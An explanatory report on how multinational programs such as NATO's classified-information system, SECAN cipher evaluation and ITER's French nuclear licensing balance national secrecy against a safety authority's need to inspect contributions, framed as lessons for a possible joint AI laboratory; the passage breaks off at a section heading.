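# Need-to-know rules for national contributions in multinational technology programs

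## National contributions, need-to-know rules and the overseer's problem

A multinational technology program is a project that several states pay for and build together, such as a fighter aircraft, a fusion reactor or a space station. Each state's national contribution is the equipment, data, code, staff or money it supplies. States often hand over a contribution without the knowledge behind it. For example, a defence ministry may deliver a finished radar to its partners but withhold the design drawings, because they would help an enemy or because the manufacturer's business depends on them.

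A safety authority, such as an aviation regulator or a nuclear licensing office, must still judge whether the complete system is safe, and it can refuse or delay the system's use. Its engineers may need the same drawings that the ministry has withheld. Governments have dealt with versions of this problem under NATO's rules for classified documents, at the ITER fusion reactor in France, in the Eurofighter and Euro Hawk aircraft programs, during inspections of uranium centrifuge plants and aboard the International Space Station. They would face it again if they built advanced AI together.

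### Who may see what

A clearance is a government's finding that it can trust a person with secrets up to a stated level. An engineer with a Secret clearance, for example, may handle Secret papers but not Top Secret ones. Need-to-know is a separate rule, under which a cleared person sees secret information only if their task requires it. If the same engineer works on landing gear, she does not get the Secret file on the radar. The UK Government's *Protecting international RESTRICTED classified information* (2020) explains that British nationals need no clearance for foreign or international material at the RESTRICTED level, but their employers may still pass it only to people who need it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *NATO Security Briefing* warns new readers of NATO documents that rank, post and level of clearance do not entitle anyone to see a given paper.

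Under one of the definitions in the *need-to-know* entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an authorized holder of the information decides whether a prospective recipient requires it for official duties. A safety inspector who asks for a drawing therefore depends on the judgment of whoever already has it.

Some information is kept in compartments, which are open only to a named group, whatever clearance others hold. NIST describes a compartment as a "nonhierarchical grouping" that controls access more finely than levels of secrecy do. American intelligence agencies use compartments for material about their sources and methods. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Access to Sensitive Compartmented Information (SCI)*, an official there needs a Top Secret clearance, a need-to-know, the approval of a granting agency and a separate non-disclosure agreement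 before seeing such material. NATO has a comparable category, ATOMAL, for American and British atomic information. Under rules summarized by the U.S. Department of Defense, a suitably cleared NASA employee may see ATOMAL material on aeronautics and space but needs a different clearance for other ATOMAL information.

Originator control is the right of the state or body that produced information to decide on its release, reclassification or declassification. If Norway gives Canada a secret report on sea ice, Canada may not pass it to Japan, or even lower its marking, until Norway agrees. Under UK Government guidance, only a government or an international organization can be an originator, so a company that writes a secret report under contract has no power to release it. An inspector who has persuaded the manufacturer to share the report still needs the originator's consent.

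### What states put in, and what they know

An in-kind contribution is made in finished goods or services instead of cash, as when a state delivers ten pumps to a joint plant. Workshare is the portion of a joint program's work that each state's industry receives. A government that pays a quarter of an aircraft's development cost will usually want its own factories to do about a quarter of the work. Both practices spread knowledge of the system across national firms, because each firm knows things about the parts it makes that the others do not.

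Agreements usually divide that knowledge by where it came from. Background information is knowledge a participant held before the program or developed outside it. Generated information, which defence contracts often call foreground, is knowledge produced within the program. In a joint sonar trial, for example, a navy's existing sonar design is background, and the recordings the partners make are generated information.

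Access depends on whether information is produced in a project or is background information brought to it. Under the *ICE-PPR MOU* (2020), an agreement on polar defence research among Canada, Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden and the United States, each state in a project promptly gives the others, free of charge, whatever its government staff produce in that project. A partner must ask for background information, which must be necessary or useful to the project. The state holding the information decides whether it is, after consulting the state that asked. Disclosure must also respect intellectual property rights and the holder's national disclosure rules. This applies the need-to-know principle between governments, with the holder again deciding what is needed. A state that signed the memorandum but did not join a particular project is treated as an outsider to that project's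 information. ITER's members make a similar distinction. Takano (2016) notes in *The framework for sharing ITER intellectual property* that rights of access to background and generated knowledge there can differ greatly.

A sealed component, often called a black box, is a part that partners may use but whose inner workings its owner does not disclose. An example is a cipher unit that allied pilots plug into their radios but may not open. The *ICE-PPR MOU* has similar terms for lent equipment, which remains the lender's property. When a state lends equipment for testing, it supplies the operating and maintenance information that the test requires, and the borrower sends back a test report. The borrower learns how the device performs, perhaps in detail, but does not receive an account of how the lender designed it.

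### Why states keep technology from partners

The oldest reason for need-to-know rules is military. A partner that knows the frequencies at which a jammer fails can defeat it, and so can any state that later buys the jammer from that partner or steals the manual. Alliances also change over the decades that a weapon stays in service, and a government cannot take back a secret it has shared.

Commercial advantage can matter as much among close allies, as in the Future Combat Air System, a fighter program of France, Germany and Spain. FlightGlobal's *Dassault chief Trappier attacks ‘aggressive’ Airbus* reported that in March 2026 Eric Trappier, chief executive of the French manufacturer Dassault Aviation, complained that Airbus did not want to work with his company. He said the governments had promised France the leadership of the manned aircraft in 2018 and that a structure with "co-leaders"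 would not work. Airbus chief executive Guillaume Faury spoke of a deadlock over governance. Three months later Germany and France dropped the joint aircraft. Rose's *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project* (2026) attributed the failure to industrial rivalry between the two companies. A day later, Euronews' *German-led fighter jet consortium launches after FCAS collapse* (2026) reported the launch of a German-led consortium.

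In FlightGlobal's account, the quarrel was over leadership and the division of work, so it would be wrong to blame the collapse on secrecy. The collapse does give manufacturers a reason for secrecy, though. Dassault's partner in March was leading a rival project in June, and would have brought to it any method Dassault had taught them.

Governments also fear leaks by well-meaning partners, because every partner has contractors, and those contractors have subcontractors. Under the *ICE-PPR MOU*, each state must legally bind its contractors not to pass on export-controlled information, except to subcontractors that are bound as well. The same duty covers firms that only bid for a contract, and the state that supplied the information can ask for their names.

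Finally, a state may hold secrets that belong to somebody else. Its aircraft may contain an American sensor, or its files a NATO assessment. The UK Government guidance forbids releasing such material to a third party without the originator's prior written consent, so a minister who is willing to share it with a partner may have no right to do so.

### Two kinds of withholding

A state can keep a component secret from its partner states, from the safety authority, or from both. These are separate decisions, and a reason for one may be a poor reason for the other.

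Suppose three states build a research submarine, and state A supplies the battery. States B and C have their own battery industries and would gladly copy A's electrode recipe, so A tells them only the battery's weight, voltage, connector shape and safe charging limits. The safety authority needs to know whether the cells can catch fire under water, so A lets the authority's engineers read the recipe and the results of tests in which A overheated and crushed cells. The engineers then tell all three states whether the battery is safe and under what conditions.

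The reverse can happen too. A and B might share the recipe under a bilateral treaty and both refuse to give it to the authority, because the authority employs engineers from C.

Medicines regulation uses the kind of separation that A wants. A company that makes a drug ingredient can send the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a confidential description of its factory and process, called a drug master file. The FDA's *Drug Master Files (DMFs)* page explains that a drug maker that buys the ingredient can refer to the file in its own application without having to see the contents. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Drug master files* (2011) lets others rely on the information "without the holder having to disclose the information to the person". The FDA reviews the file's technical contents when it reviews an application that refers to it, but does not approve or disapprove the file itself.

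The analogy is weak in one respect, because these companies are under one country's law and the FDA does not compete with them. A multinational safety authority may consist of people on loan from the states that compete with the owner, and they will go home afterwards. How far disclosure to the authority differs from disclosure to the partners therefore depends on whom the authority employs and what its staff may write down. Its verdict can also reveal information, since a precise limit on charging temperature is a clue to the chemistry. The arrangement also has a drawback for B and C, whose crews have to take the battery's safety on trust.

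### The owner's choice

A simple model helps to sort the cases. It is this report's own, a deliberate simplification and not a finding from the literature. The owner of a secret component lets the safety authority look when

*q* × *L* < *R*

where *q* is the added chance that the secret leaks through the authority, *L* is the loss to the owner if it does, and *R* is the cost that the owner itself bears by refusing. That cost might be a withheld licence, a fine, a delay, or the danger to its own people from a part that nobody independent has examined.

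Suppose *L* is 100, in whatever unit the owner uses, and *q* is 5%, so the expected loss from opening the component is 5. The owner refuses if its loss from refusing, *R*, is 2, and agrees if *R* is 10. The highest leak risk it will tolerate is *R*/*L*, which is 2% in the first case and 10% in the second.

The words "the owner itself" matter because an owner's decision depends on its share of the cost of refusing, as well as on how secret the component is. Suppose a refusal delays the whole program at a total cost of 40, while opening the component would cause its owner an expected loss of 5. An owner that bears a quarter of the delay cost would lose 10 by refusing, so it opens the component. An owner whose contract leaves it with a twentieth would lose only 2, so it refuses, and the program spends 40 to spare one member an expected loss of 5.

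An authority can change the answer in three ways. It can lower *q*, for instance by sending two inspectors who take no copies, lower *L* by asking for less, or raise *R* by penalizing refusal. The inequality describes an owner whose component is already in the program, but raising *R* also affects whether owners supply components at all. If supplying a component is worth 4 to its owner, who would then lose 5 by opening it or 10 by refusing, the owner ends up worse off either way. It would therefore withhold the component or send an older one that it does not mind showing, so tough access rules can leave the authority with less to inspect and the program with worse parts.

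The model's largest omission is domestic law, which may forbid disclosure whatever the balance of risks. An official willing to risk 5 to avoid 10 still cannot sign the release. If the secret came from a third state, that state decides, and refusal usually does it no harm, so its own *R* is close to zero and it has little reason to agree. The model also omits reputation and repeated dealings. A state that refuses today may meet a refusal when it wants to see a partner's component next year, while a state that agrees may set a precedent for every later component. Finally, no one knows *q* and *L* very accurately, and the owner, who knows more about *L* than the authority does, has an obvious motive to exaggerate it.

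### The question for a joint AI lab

Several governments might set up one laboratory to develop advanced AI, with each supplying its own data, code, models or hardware. Some of these contributions would be secret, for the same reasons that states guard radars and batteries. The laboratory's safety authority would have to judge a system built from them, and a hidden fault in any one could make the whole system unsafe. The authority would therefore need a way to check what a member state has supplied without driving that state to withhold it.

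## NATO: classified information under its originator's control

NATO's member states have shared classified information under common rules since the 1950s, and other programs, including Eurofighter, later built on those rules. The alliance now has 32 members, and an officer in one of them routinely reads papers from several others. NATO's security rules deal mostly with documents. Its inspectors visit member states, and one of its agencies examines secret cipher machines on behalf of all the allies, but it has no safety authority like those that license reactors.

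The basic obligation is in a 1997 treaty, the Agreement between the Parties to the North Atlantic Treaty for the Security of Information. Members agreed to protect classified information that any of them submits to NATO, keep its original classification, use it only for the alliance's purposes, and not disclose it to non-members without the originator's consent. The North Atlantic Council, in which every member has a seat, sets more detailed rules in its security policy, C-M(2002)49. A Security Committee adds directives, including one on handling documents.

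NATO rewrote both the policy and that directive in 2020. In a covering note that Ukraine's security service posted in February 2026, NATO (2026) said the new policy, C-M(2002)49-REV1, resulted from "a major and comprehensive review". The review changed the basic principles and the rules on personnel, buildings and documents, and added a separate part on dealings with outsiders. Bulgaria's information security commission, DKSI, lists the revised policy with the new directive, AC/35-D/2002-REV5.

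### Levels, clearances and access

NATO grades information by the harm that a leak would do to the alliance. Under NATO's *Directive on the Security of Information* (2012), the predecessor of the 2020 directive, a leak of COSMIC TOP SECRET information would do exceptionally grave damage, a leak of NATO SECRET information grave damage, and a leak of NATO CONFIDENTIAL information damage. The lowest level, NATO RESTRICTED, is for information whose disclosure would harm NATO's interests or effectiveness. (COSMIC has nothing to do with space. It marks a top-secret document as NATO's.)

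Each NATO member state clears its own nationals to read classified documents, and the other members accept its decision. NATO does not investigate these people itself. If a Greek officer is to join a NATO command, the Greek authorities check her background and send the command a certificate. Her superiors there then decide which documents her job requires.

A security clearance certificate could go out of date. Under the 1974 revision of NATO's *Security within the North Atlantic Treaty Organization*, which preceded the present policy, a state that learned something worrying about one of its nationals at a NATO command could either inform the command, as far as its own national security permitted, or withdraw the person's clearance. If the person was Greek, for example, the other members depended on Athens both to find a problem and to act on it, and Athens might be unable to explain the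 problem without revealing its own secrets.

Under the 1974 rules, anyone who held a classified document was responsible for checking that the next reader was authorized to see it. COSMIC TOP SECRET documents have tighter controls. An official must name the people who may see them, and a registry, or records office, tracks every copy. Under the 2012 directive, each registry counted its top-secret holdings at least once a year and checked that documents had the right number of pages.

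### One document, from a national file to an outside request

Suppose the Dutch navy has a report, classified as a Dutch state secret, on how well its sonar finds mines in shallow, muddy water. NATO's rules do not yet apply to the report, and no NATO official has a right to read it or even to learn that it exists.

Officials in The Hague can now keep the report, give it to Belgium alone, or release it to NATO. They can also release part of it. In this example, they release the measurements but withhold an appendix that explains the signal processing. NATO encouraged its own staff to put more sensitive material in appendices so that the main text could be shared more widely.

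The officials mark each page NATO SECRET at the top and bottom. Where possible, they also classify each paragraph separately, which makes it easier to decide later who may see which part. As the originator, the Netherlands controls the classification level, so a Canadian reader who thinks the report only deserves CONFIDENTIAL can tell the Dutch but cannot change the level himself. UK Government guidance has the same rule for international material at the RESTRICTED level.

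The Dutch choose the report's initial recipients, for example NATO's maritime command and the mine-warfare staffs of six allies. Registries record when each copy arrives. After that, the Dutch have less control over the report. Under the 2012 directive, a Turkish staff officer could have it translated into Turkish without asking the Dutch, as long as the translation kept the markings, carried a copy number and went only to people who needed it. An Italian analyst could quote a paragraph in an Italian paper for colleagues who had an Italian clearance at the right level but no authorization to see NATO documents.

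Two years later Australia, which is not a NATO member, asks the maritime command for the report. Before sending it, the command needs the consent of the Netherlands, under the 1997 treaty, and a decision from within NATO. The North Atlantic Council makes the final decision on releasing NATO classified information to outsiders, though it delegates many of these decisions to committees. Australia also has to show that it will protect what it receives, normally through a security agreement with NATO. The 2012 directive had a standard form, called a security assurance, for a recipient's written undertakings.

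If the Dutch like the idea, they can take the simpler route of giving Australia their own national version directly, since the report is still theirs. They can also refuse, and the other members cannot overrule them.

The request becomes harder to settle if the maritime command has merged the Dutch measurements with Danish and Polish ones in a study of the Baltic. Under the 2012 directive, the command's staff had to carry over any restrictions from the original reports and consider whether the combined study needed a higher classification than its parts. Release to Australia would then need the agreement of all three states. The same problem arises when NATO wants to declassify an old study. A state that objected to declassifying its share had to name the earliest date or event at which it would agree or reconsider, but it could still refuse at that point.

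If the originator cannot be identified, perhaps because an office closed decades ago, a successor body or a higher authority makes the decision after consulting the states with an interest in the subject.

### How far the originator's control reaches

Originator control gives a state something close to a veto over who outside NATO reads its information, but not over who reads it among the members, although descriptions of the rule often suggest otherwise. The 1974 text explicitly let classified information that a member had contributed circulate inside NATO "without reference to the originator", on the basis of need-to-know. The originator chose the first recipients of more sensitive documents, but those recipients could authorize wider distribution.

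The 1974 rules also split ownership. The information still belonged to its originator, but the word NATO on the cover meant that the document belonged to NATO. In practice, the originator's ownership gave it control over release to outsiders, while NATO's ownership let the staff do their work.

The 2012 directive allowed an originator to add a note restricting a document further, for instance by forbidding any copying of certain paragraphs without its permission. The directive reserved such notes for exceptional circumstances, to be used "as infrequently as possible". A recipient who worked in another language could still translate a document that carried one.

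The 2020 texts replaced these provisions, whose details on copying, extracts and translation show how the alliance worked until then but may not describe current practice. A member that plans to contribute something sensitive should check the wording of AC/35-D/2002-REV5 before assuming that it has a veto or that the information will circulate freely. The underlying treaty is unchanged, though, and its consent clause covers disclosure to non-members, so it does not give the Netherlands a say over which Turkish officer reads the sonar report.

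An alliance that plans to fight together has to accept that its staffs will share papers without asking the originator to approve each new reader. If they needed that approval, a commander who had to clear a strait within hours might have to wait for an office in another capital to open.

This arrangement makes a state's first decision, whether to contribute at all, very important. The 1997 treaty governs information that a state has submitted but does not require it to submit any. The Netherlands, for example, can sit in every committee on mine warfare without mentioning its sonar trials.

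The model from the previous section shows why an owner might do so. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 31 other members has a 0.2% chance of leaking a report that goes to all of them. If these chances are independent, the chance that at least one member leaks it is about 6%. If a leak would do the owner 100 units of harm, the expected harm is about 6 units, compared with 0.2 if the owner shares the report with one trusted ally. NATO has no formal penalty, such as a fine or the loss of a vote, for withholding information. But withholding leaves allies worse informed, and the resulting harm may be large in a war and hard to notice in peacetime. States often resolve this by sharing in smaller groups. The Five Eyes intelligence partnership, for example, consists of three NATO members (the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada) and two states outside the alliance, Australia and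 New Zealand.

So NATO's files contain what its members were willing to let circulate, not everything they know. Even a safety engineer with full access to those files could not tell whether a missing appendix contained anything she needed.

### ATOMAL: a compartment inside the alliance

ATOMAL, the atomic category, is the clearest exception to easy circulation. It has its own treaty, the 1964 Agreement for Co-operation Regarding Atomic Information, because American law allows atomic secrets to be shared only under a special agreement. The treaty limits the use of American contributions to making defence plans, training people to use nuclear weapons and defend against them, assessing enemies' nuclear capabilities, and developing aircraft and missiles that can carry nuclear weapons.

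A document in the ATOMAL category has a double marking, such as NATO SECRET ATOMAL. A Belgian planner with ordinary access to NATO SECRET papers may not open it without a separate authorization and briefing, and a separate control system tracks the document. The originating state also has far more control over who reads it than it has for ordinary NATO papers. Under the 1964 treaty, the United States may limit how far its information spreads, specify the categories of people who may see it, and add other restrictions it thinks necessary.

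Limits on how information is used matter as much as limits on who may read it. An allied air force that is to carry an American bomb has to know its weight, its shape and how it connects to the aircraft, but not how the warhead works. The allies therefore rely on American assurances about what is inside a sealed component, even though an error would be extremely serious.

ATOMAL suggests that stricter control can bring more information into a joint system, since the United States would be very unlikely to put atomic secrets into ordinary NATO circulation. But it is weak evidence for a general rule. Two states supply all the information and the other members have nothing comparable to offer in return, so the suppliers could largely set the terms. The separate authorizations, registers and briefings also take considerable effort, which the allies accept for a narrow class of documents. If each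 of the 32 members demanded a similar compartment for a technology it wanted to protect, staff would spend much of their time checking who was allowed access.

### What NATO's inspectors may check

The NATO Office of Security, part of the alliance's headquarters, surveys how member states protect NATO classified information. A national security authority in each state is responsible for this protection day to day and is the office's counterpart during the surveys. The inspectors check whether strongrooms are secure, whether readers have clearances, and whether registries can account for their documents.

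Under the 2012 directive, the office also received an annual count of COSMIC TOP SECRET documents for each member's central registries, due by 31 March. A registry could account for a document by producing it with all its pages, or by showing a receipt from another registry, a certificate of destruction or a notice that the document's classification had changed.

The inspectors' mandate covers only NATO information. They have no right to see purely national files, even those stored nearby, and they cannot require the Dutch ministry to hand over its missing appendix. They also do not judge whether a document is accurate. If the Dutch report exaggerated the sonar's performance, even a flawless inspection of every registry that held a copy would not reveal the error.

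NATO has shown that states will admit outside inspectors to sensitive buildings when the inspectors' task is to protect secrets. A safety authority has nearly the opposite task. It wants to know whether a sonar works, for example, and cares about security mainly because the sonar's owner does. NATO's experience is therefore little evidence of whether the same states would admit people who want to read the secrets and assess them.

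### Secret cipher machines for common use

Cipher equipment is the one area in which NATO regularly asks for such an opinion. Allied ships need compatible machines to talk to each other without an enemy listening. Many of these machines come from a single member state whose government keeps parts of the design secret, because a detailed description would help an enemy look for weaknesses. But a flaw in the machine would expose the messages of everyone who uses it. The allies therefore need to know whether the machine is sound, but the owner does not want to tell 31 governments how it works.

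NATO uses second-party evaluation, in which another state's qualified agency examines the product and reports a verdict. An agency called SECAN does this work. It is hosted by the United States and answers to the Military Committee, the alliance's senior military body. The Military Committee has to approve equipment for the higher levels of classified traffic, and SECAN's evaluation is the technical basis for its decision. At lower levels, NATO has accepted approval by a member state's own authority.

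The EU has a similar system, set out in Council Decision 2013/488/EU, the security rules for EU classified information. The approval authority of a member state first evaluates and approves the product. The product must then pass a second evaluation by an "appropriately qualified authority" from a member state that had no part in designing or manufacturing it. A committee of national security experts considers the result and recommends approval. The Council approves products that protect information at the SECRET and TOP SECRET levels, and its Secretary-General approves those for the two lower levels.

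Under the EU rules, the depth of the second evaluation depends on the highest level of information that the product is to protect. Member states may use nationally approved products for the two lower levels in their own systems. The Council or the Secretary-General can also waive the requirements on operational grounds and grant interim approval for a limited period, so a product may carry real traffic before the second evaluator has finished.

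A serious evaluation of a cipher machine covers the algorithm, how the machine generates and stores keys, the design documents and the machine itself, which the evaluators try to break. The other members learn that the product is approved, up to what level, and under what conditions they may use it, but they do not receive the algorithm or the design. The owner's secret therefore reaches only one additional agency. With the earlier illustrative figures, the chance of a leak falls from 6% back to 0.2%.

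The owner's incentives also differ from those of the Dutch navy with its sonar report. A state that declines to release a report loses very little. A state that declines an evaluation keeps its design secret, but its machine cannot be approved for the traffic that partners wanted it for, and the manufacturer may lose most of its market. In the model's terms, *R* is large and *q* is small, so it is not surprising that states submit their products.

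Everyone else has to trust the evaluator. They have to believe that its engineers are good enough to find a subtle flaw, that the machines they buy are the same as the one it examined, and that it would tell them about any flaw it found. The last is a real worry with ciphers, because the national agencies that know most about protecting messages are often the ones that read other people's. An agency that finds a weakness in an ally's machine could secretly use it instead of reporting it.

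Suspicion has some historical basis. In 2020 journalists revealed that the American and West German intelligence services had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and had sold many governments, including some NATO members, equipment whose messages the two services could read. The affair shows that allies have been willing to exploit each other's ciphers, and that customers can rely for decades on a machine with a weakness that somebody else knows about. The machines were commercial products, however, and the affair does not show that anyone has abused a NATO evaluation.

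The EU requires the second evaluator to come from a state uninvolved in making the product. An agency with no stake in the product's sales has less reason to overlook a fault, though it may still have a reason to keep the fault to itself. The EU has several qualified agencies, so owners need not all show their designs to the same ally. NATO relies on SECAN, which gives the alliance's most powerful member, the United States, a great deal of knowledge about allied ciphers. A state might accept that from the United States in NATO but refuse it from a commercial competitor elsewhere, which matters for any attempt to apply the method to AI models.

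## ITER: components supplied in kind under one nuclear licence

ITER, a fusion reactor that some proposals for a joint AI laboratory take as a model, stands in southern France, but factories in Asia, Europe and North America make its parts. The French nuclear regulator licenses the whole machine and can stop its assembly. NATO has no comparable body that can forbid a member to use its own sonar.

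ITER is a tokamak, a machine whose magnets hold very hot hydrogen inside a ring-shaped steel chamber so that the nuclei fuse and release energy. Its members are Euratom (the EU's atomic energy community), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006), which they signed in November 2006, created the ITER Organization, an international body with its own staff, to build and run the reactor.

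### Who builds what

Members contribute mostly in kind. Under Article 8 of the Agreement, each member works through a Domestic Agency, which orders components from industry and delivers them to the site. Europe's is Fusion for Energy. Europe bears about 45% of the construction cost and the other six members about 9% each. Genova 24's *Fusion For Energy, l'Europa consegna l'ultimo settore del Vacuum Vessel di Iter* (2026) describes the European contribution as almost half of the project.

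Members also pay some cash into the ITER Organization's budget. By the end of 2024, these payments totalled €1.81 billion, including €657 million from Euratom, €358 million from Japan and €110 million from the United States (ITER, 2025).

A single section of the reactor combines components from several members. According to Hoist Magazine, the first section ITER assembled includes a sector of the steel vessel and its thermal shield from Korea, shielding inside the sector's walls from India, a port from Russia and two magnet coils from Japan. Europe supplied the overhead cranes that lifted it.

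Members also share the production of identical parts. The vessel has nine sectors of about 440 tonnes each, of which Europe made five and Korea four. Europe made ten of the D-shaped coils that surround the vessel, and Japan made nine, including a spare.

One reason was a shortage of manufacturing capacity. Barabaschi (2025) writes in *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* that the world's factories used to make about 15 tonnes a year of niobium-tin strand, a superconducting wire, but ITER needed several hundred tonnes. Nine suppliers in six ITER members eventually made almost 700 tonnes in about eight years.

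Members also want their own firms to learn how to build fusion reactors. When the last European vessel sector left for the site in 2026, Marc Lachaise, director of Fusion for Energy, told Genova 24 that European companies had built the sector at a time when know-how was decisive in the race for fusion. If Korea had made all nine sectors, those companies would have learned much less.

Duplication means that parts from different factories have to fit together, though the factories may work differently. Barabaschi, ITER's director-general, describes how Europe split the production of its coils among three groups of companies, each responsible for one phase, whereas each of Japan's two suppliers managed the whole process. The division of work can also change. World Nuclear News' *Korea completes delivery of ITER vessel sectors* reports that two of Korea's four sectors were originally Europe's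 to make, and that the work moved to Korea in 2016.

### What an owner must open

Article 10 commits the members and the ITER Organization to "the widest appropriate dissemination" of the information and intellectual property they generate in the project. An Annex on Information and Intellectual Property sets out the details, with separate duties for background and generated property.

Either kind may include confidential information, meaning documented know-how or trade secrets that the owner has not published and has shared only under a duty of confidence.

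The table shows a member's duties for intellectual property that it or its suppliers have generated or built into a component. The duties on background intellectual property for the ITER Organization and for public research apply only where the project needs that property, for example to build or repair the reactor.

| Type of property | To the ITER Organization | To other members, for public fusion research | To other members, for commercial fusion |
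|---|---|---|---|
| Generated | Free, irrevocable licence | Free, irrevocable licence | A licence on terms as good as those offered to outsiders |
| Background, not confidential | Free, irrevocable licence | Free, irrevocable licence | Best efforts to supply the component or license the property |
| Background, confidential | Free, irrevocable licence to use it for building, running and repairing ITER | Best efforts to sell a licence or the finished item | Best efforts to supply the component or license the property |

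Clause 4.2.3, on confidential background information, is the important provision for safety. It requires a member to give the ITER Organization access to such information if the organization needs it to construct or operate the reactor, to maintain or repair the item, or "for safety, for quality assurance and quality control reasons as required by regulatory authorities". The duty also applies if the ITER Council, in which all members sit, decides before a public procurement that the information is necessary.

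That last ground does not appear in the clauses on sharing with other members. Suppose a Japanese firm attaches tungsten tiles to a cooling pipe by a secret process, and the French regulator asks for proof that the tiles will stay on. Japan must ensure that the ITER Organization can use the details of the process to answer. The United States has no such right if it wants to copy the process, but it can ask for a commercial licence or finished tiles, and Japan must use its "best efforts" to provide one or the other. The Annex therefore treats secrecy toward the overseer separately from secrecy toward partners, much as state A did with its submarine battery in the earlier example.

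The owner gets some protection in return. The information must be marked confidential and transferred under a confidentiality arrangement, and the ITER Organization may use it only for the purposes in the clause. If the organization misuses the information, it pays compensation. However, all members fund its budget, so the owner's government would pay part of that compensation.

A leak is still possible, because some of the organization's staff are on loan from members, and staff appointments last up to five years at a time. Article 7 forbids staff to take instructions from any government, but they may later work for a competitor of the firm whose process they have read about.

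Article 20(5) limits the duty further by providing that nothing in the Agreement requires members to transfer technology "contrary to national export control or related laws and regulations". The Annex is part of the Agreement, so the exception seems to cover clause 4.2.3 too. If so, the United States could withhold a document without breaking the treaty if American export law forbade its release, even if the regulator had asked for it.

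Many of the secrets belong to companies, which did not sign the treaty, so the members put the duties into their supply contracts. Fusion for Energy's *Intellectual Property Provisions*, a model contract annex, requires a supplier to declare its background property before signing and mark anything confidential. The supplier must also obtain the necessary rights to any of the property that belongs to a third party. Under clause 4.2.3, it must give the ITER Organization access when Fusion for Energy asks.

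Grammatico (2013), one of ITER's legal advisers, warns in the presentation *Intellectual Property in the ITER Legal Framework* that contractors cannot call their reports proprietary once the contract has started. A factory therefore has no obvious basis for withholding its measurements of a part on the grounds that they might reveal how it works. Under the European model contract, if a supplier cannot repair an item within a reasonable time and at a reasonable price, its intellectual property does not prevent Fusion for Energy from hiring somebody else.

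Declarations and licences go into a shared database. Takano explains that the Domestic Agencies can also use it to see what other members have declared. A partner may learn from an entry that a secret exists without learning its content.

### One operator for everybody's parts

International organizations usually have immunity from national authorities. The ITER Organization has privileges and immunities too, but under Article 12 they do not reduce its duty to follow the laws listed in Article 14. That article requires it to "observe applicable national laws and regulations of the Host State", France, on subjects that include nuclear safety, radiation protection and licensing.

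A French decree of November 2012 authorized the organization to create the reactor as a nuclear installation. This made the organization a nuclear operator under French law, supervised by the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN). In 2025, ASN merged with its technical support institute to form the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection (ASNR). The Agreement also makes ITER's director-general responsible for safety and for the "quality and fitness" of components.

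If a Korean vessel sector has a bad weld, the regulator takes the matter up with the ITER Organization, which is legally responsible. But the organization did not sign the shipyard's contract. The Korean Domestic Agency chose the shipyard and can withhold payment, so the organization has to rely on an agency of one of its own members to get the weld fixed.

The arrangement also gives the French regulator, ASN, authority over the technology of all seven members. France takes part in ITER through Euratom, and ASN's experts may read confidential material from firms that compete with French ones. The members accepted this when they chose the site. A regulator does not sell reactors, so its staff have less use for a trade secret than a rival manufacturer would.

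### How the duties reach a foreign factory

A French ministerial order of February 2012 requires a nuclear operator to define requirements for components that matter to safety, pass those requirements on to its contractors, supervise the work and report significant deviations to the regulator. French inspectors cannot give orders to a Korean shipyard, so the requirements have to reach it through contracts. The ITER Organization puts them into its arrangement with the Korean agency, the agency puts them into its contract with the shipyard, and the shipyard does the same with its suppliers.

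Defect reports take the same route in reverse. Suppose a technician at the shipyard finds that a steel edge is 8 mm out of place. The shipyard records the deviation and informs the Korean agency, which informs the ITER Organization. Engineers there decide whether to accept the edge, request a repair or reject the part, and whether they must tell the regulator. At every stage, the report can lose detail, and someone's schedule would be easier to keep if the edge were accepted.

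Article 13 requires every member to host a field team of the ITER Organization, so the organization can have its own people near the factories and does not have to rely on reports alone. Independent inspectors are also involved. French rules long treated the vessel as nuclear pressure equipment, a category developed for conventional nuclear power stations. HD Hyundai (2026), whose shipbuilding company made the Korean sectors, lists those rules among the standards it had to meet.

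In April 2026, the regulator took the vessel out of that category. ITER had argued that magnetic forces, not cooling-water pressure, determine how strong the vessel has to be. The ITER Organization must still define safety requirements for the vessel and, under ASNR's *Décision nº 2026-DC-042* (2026), send a list of them within twelve months. It must also hire an outside body, already authorized by the regulator, to check manufacture, installation and repairs, but it decides how often those checks happen. ITER (2026) welcomed the decision as better suited to fusion, and added that the vessel would remain under ASNR's oversight as the first barrier confining radioactive material.

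The regulator's strongest tool is the hold point, a stage that the operator may not pass without approval. In 2014, ASN let ITER pour the concrete slab under the reactor, but asked it to prove, before placing equipment on the slab, that it could bear the final loads. Another hold point, set in 2013, covers the start of tokamak assembly. Perrier, who was ITER's head of safety and quality, explains in *Tokamak assembly hold point* (2022) that it prevents ITER from welding the first two vessel sectors together in the reactor pit, a step ITER considers irreversible.

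ASN can use a hold point without first working out which factory is to blame. It can leave the hold in place until the ITER Organization has a satisfactory answer, which the organization must get from the member concerned.

### The halt of January 2022

On 1 February 2021, ITER asked for approval to start assembly, and the regulator, ASN, had a year to decide. On 25 January 2022, ASN told ITER's director-general that it would not lift the hold point on assembly and gave seven groups of reasons (ASN, 2022).

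Six of them concerned ITER's analysis of the reactor as a whole. ITER expected a larger total neutron dose than the design allowed for. Its maps of radiation levels did not show that workers would be safe, partly because they did not properly account for materials becoming radioactive over time. ITER had not finished designing the shielding, which adds weight to the slab. Its model of the building left out recent changes in weight, some earthquake conditions and the fact that the slab had come away from some of its earthquake bearings. It was also uncertain how much radioactive material an accident could release.

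The remaining reason concerned the first two vessel sectors to reach the site, which a member had delivered. They had the wrong dimensions, so ASN could not be sure that the planned methods for welding them and checking the welds would work. It urged ITER to do nothing to those sectors that would be difficult to reverse, and recommended a thorough design review with outside participants before ITER applied again.

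Perrier told the public about the dimensional problem on 28 February, describing it as "some limited dimensional nonconformities". He wrote that the regulator's decision had not affected the assembly schedule, since the second section was months from completion. In May, ITER lowered the first complete section into the pit. ITER interpreted the hold point as allowing this because nobody had welded anything to the section.

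### The vessel and the thermal shield

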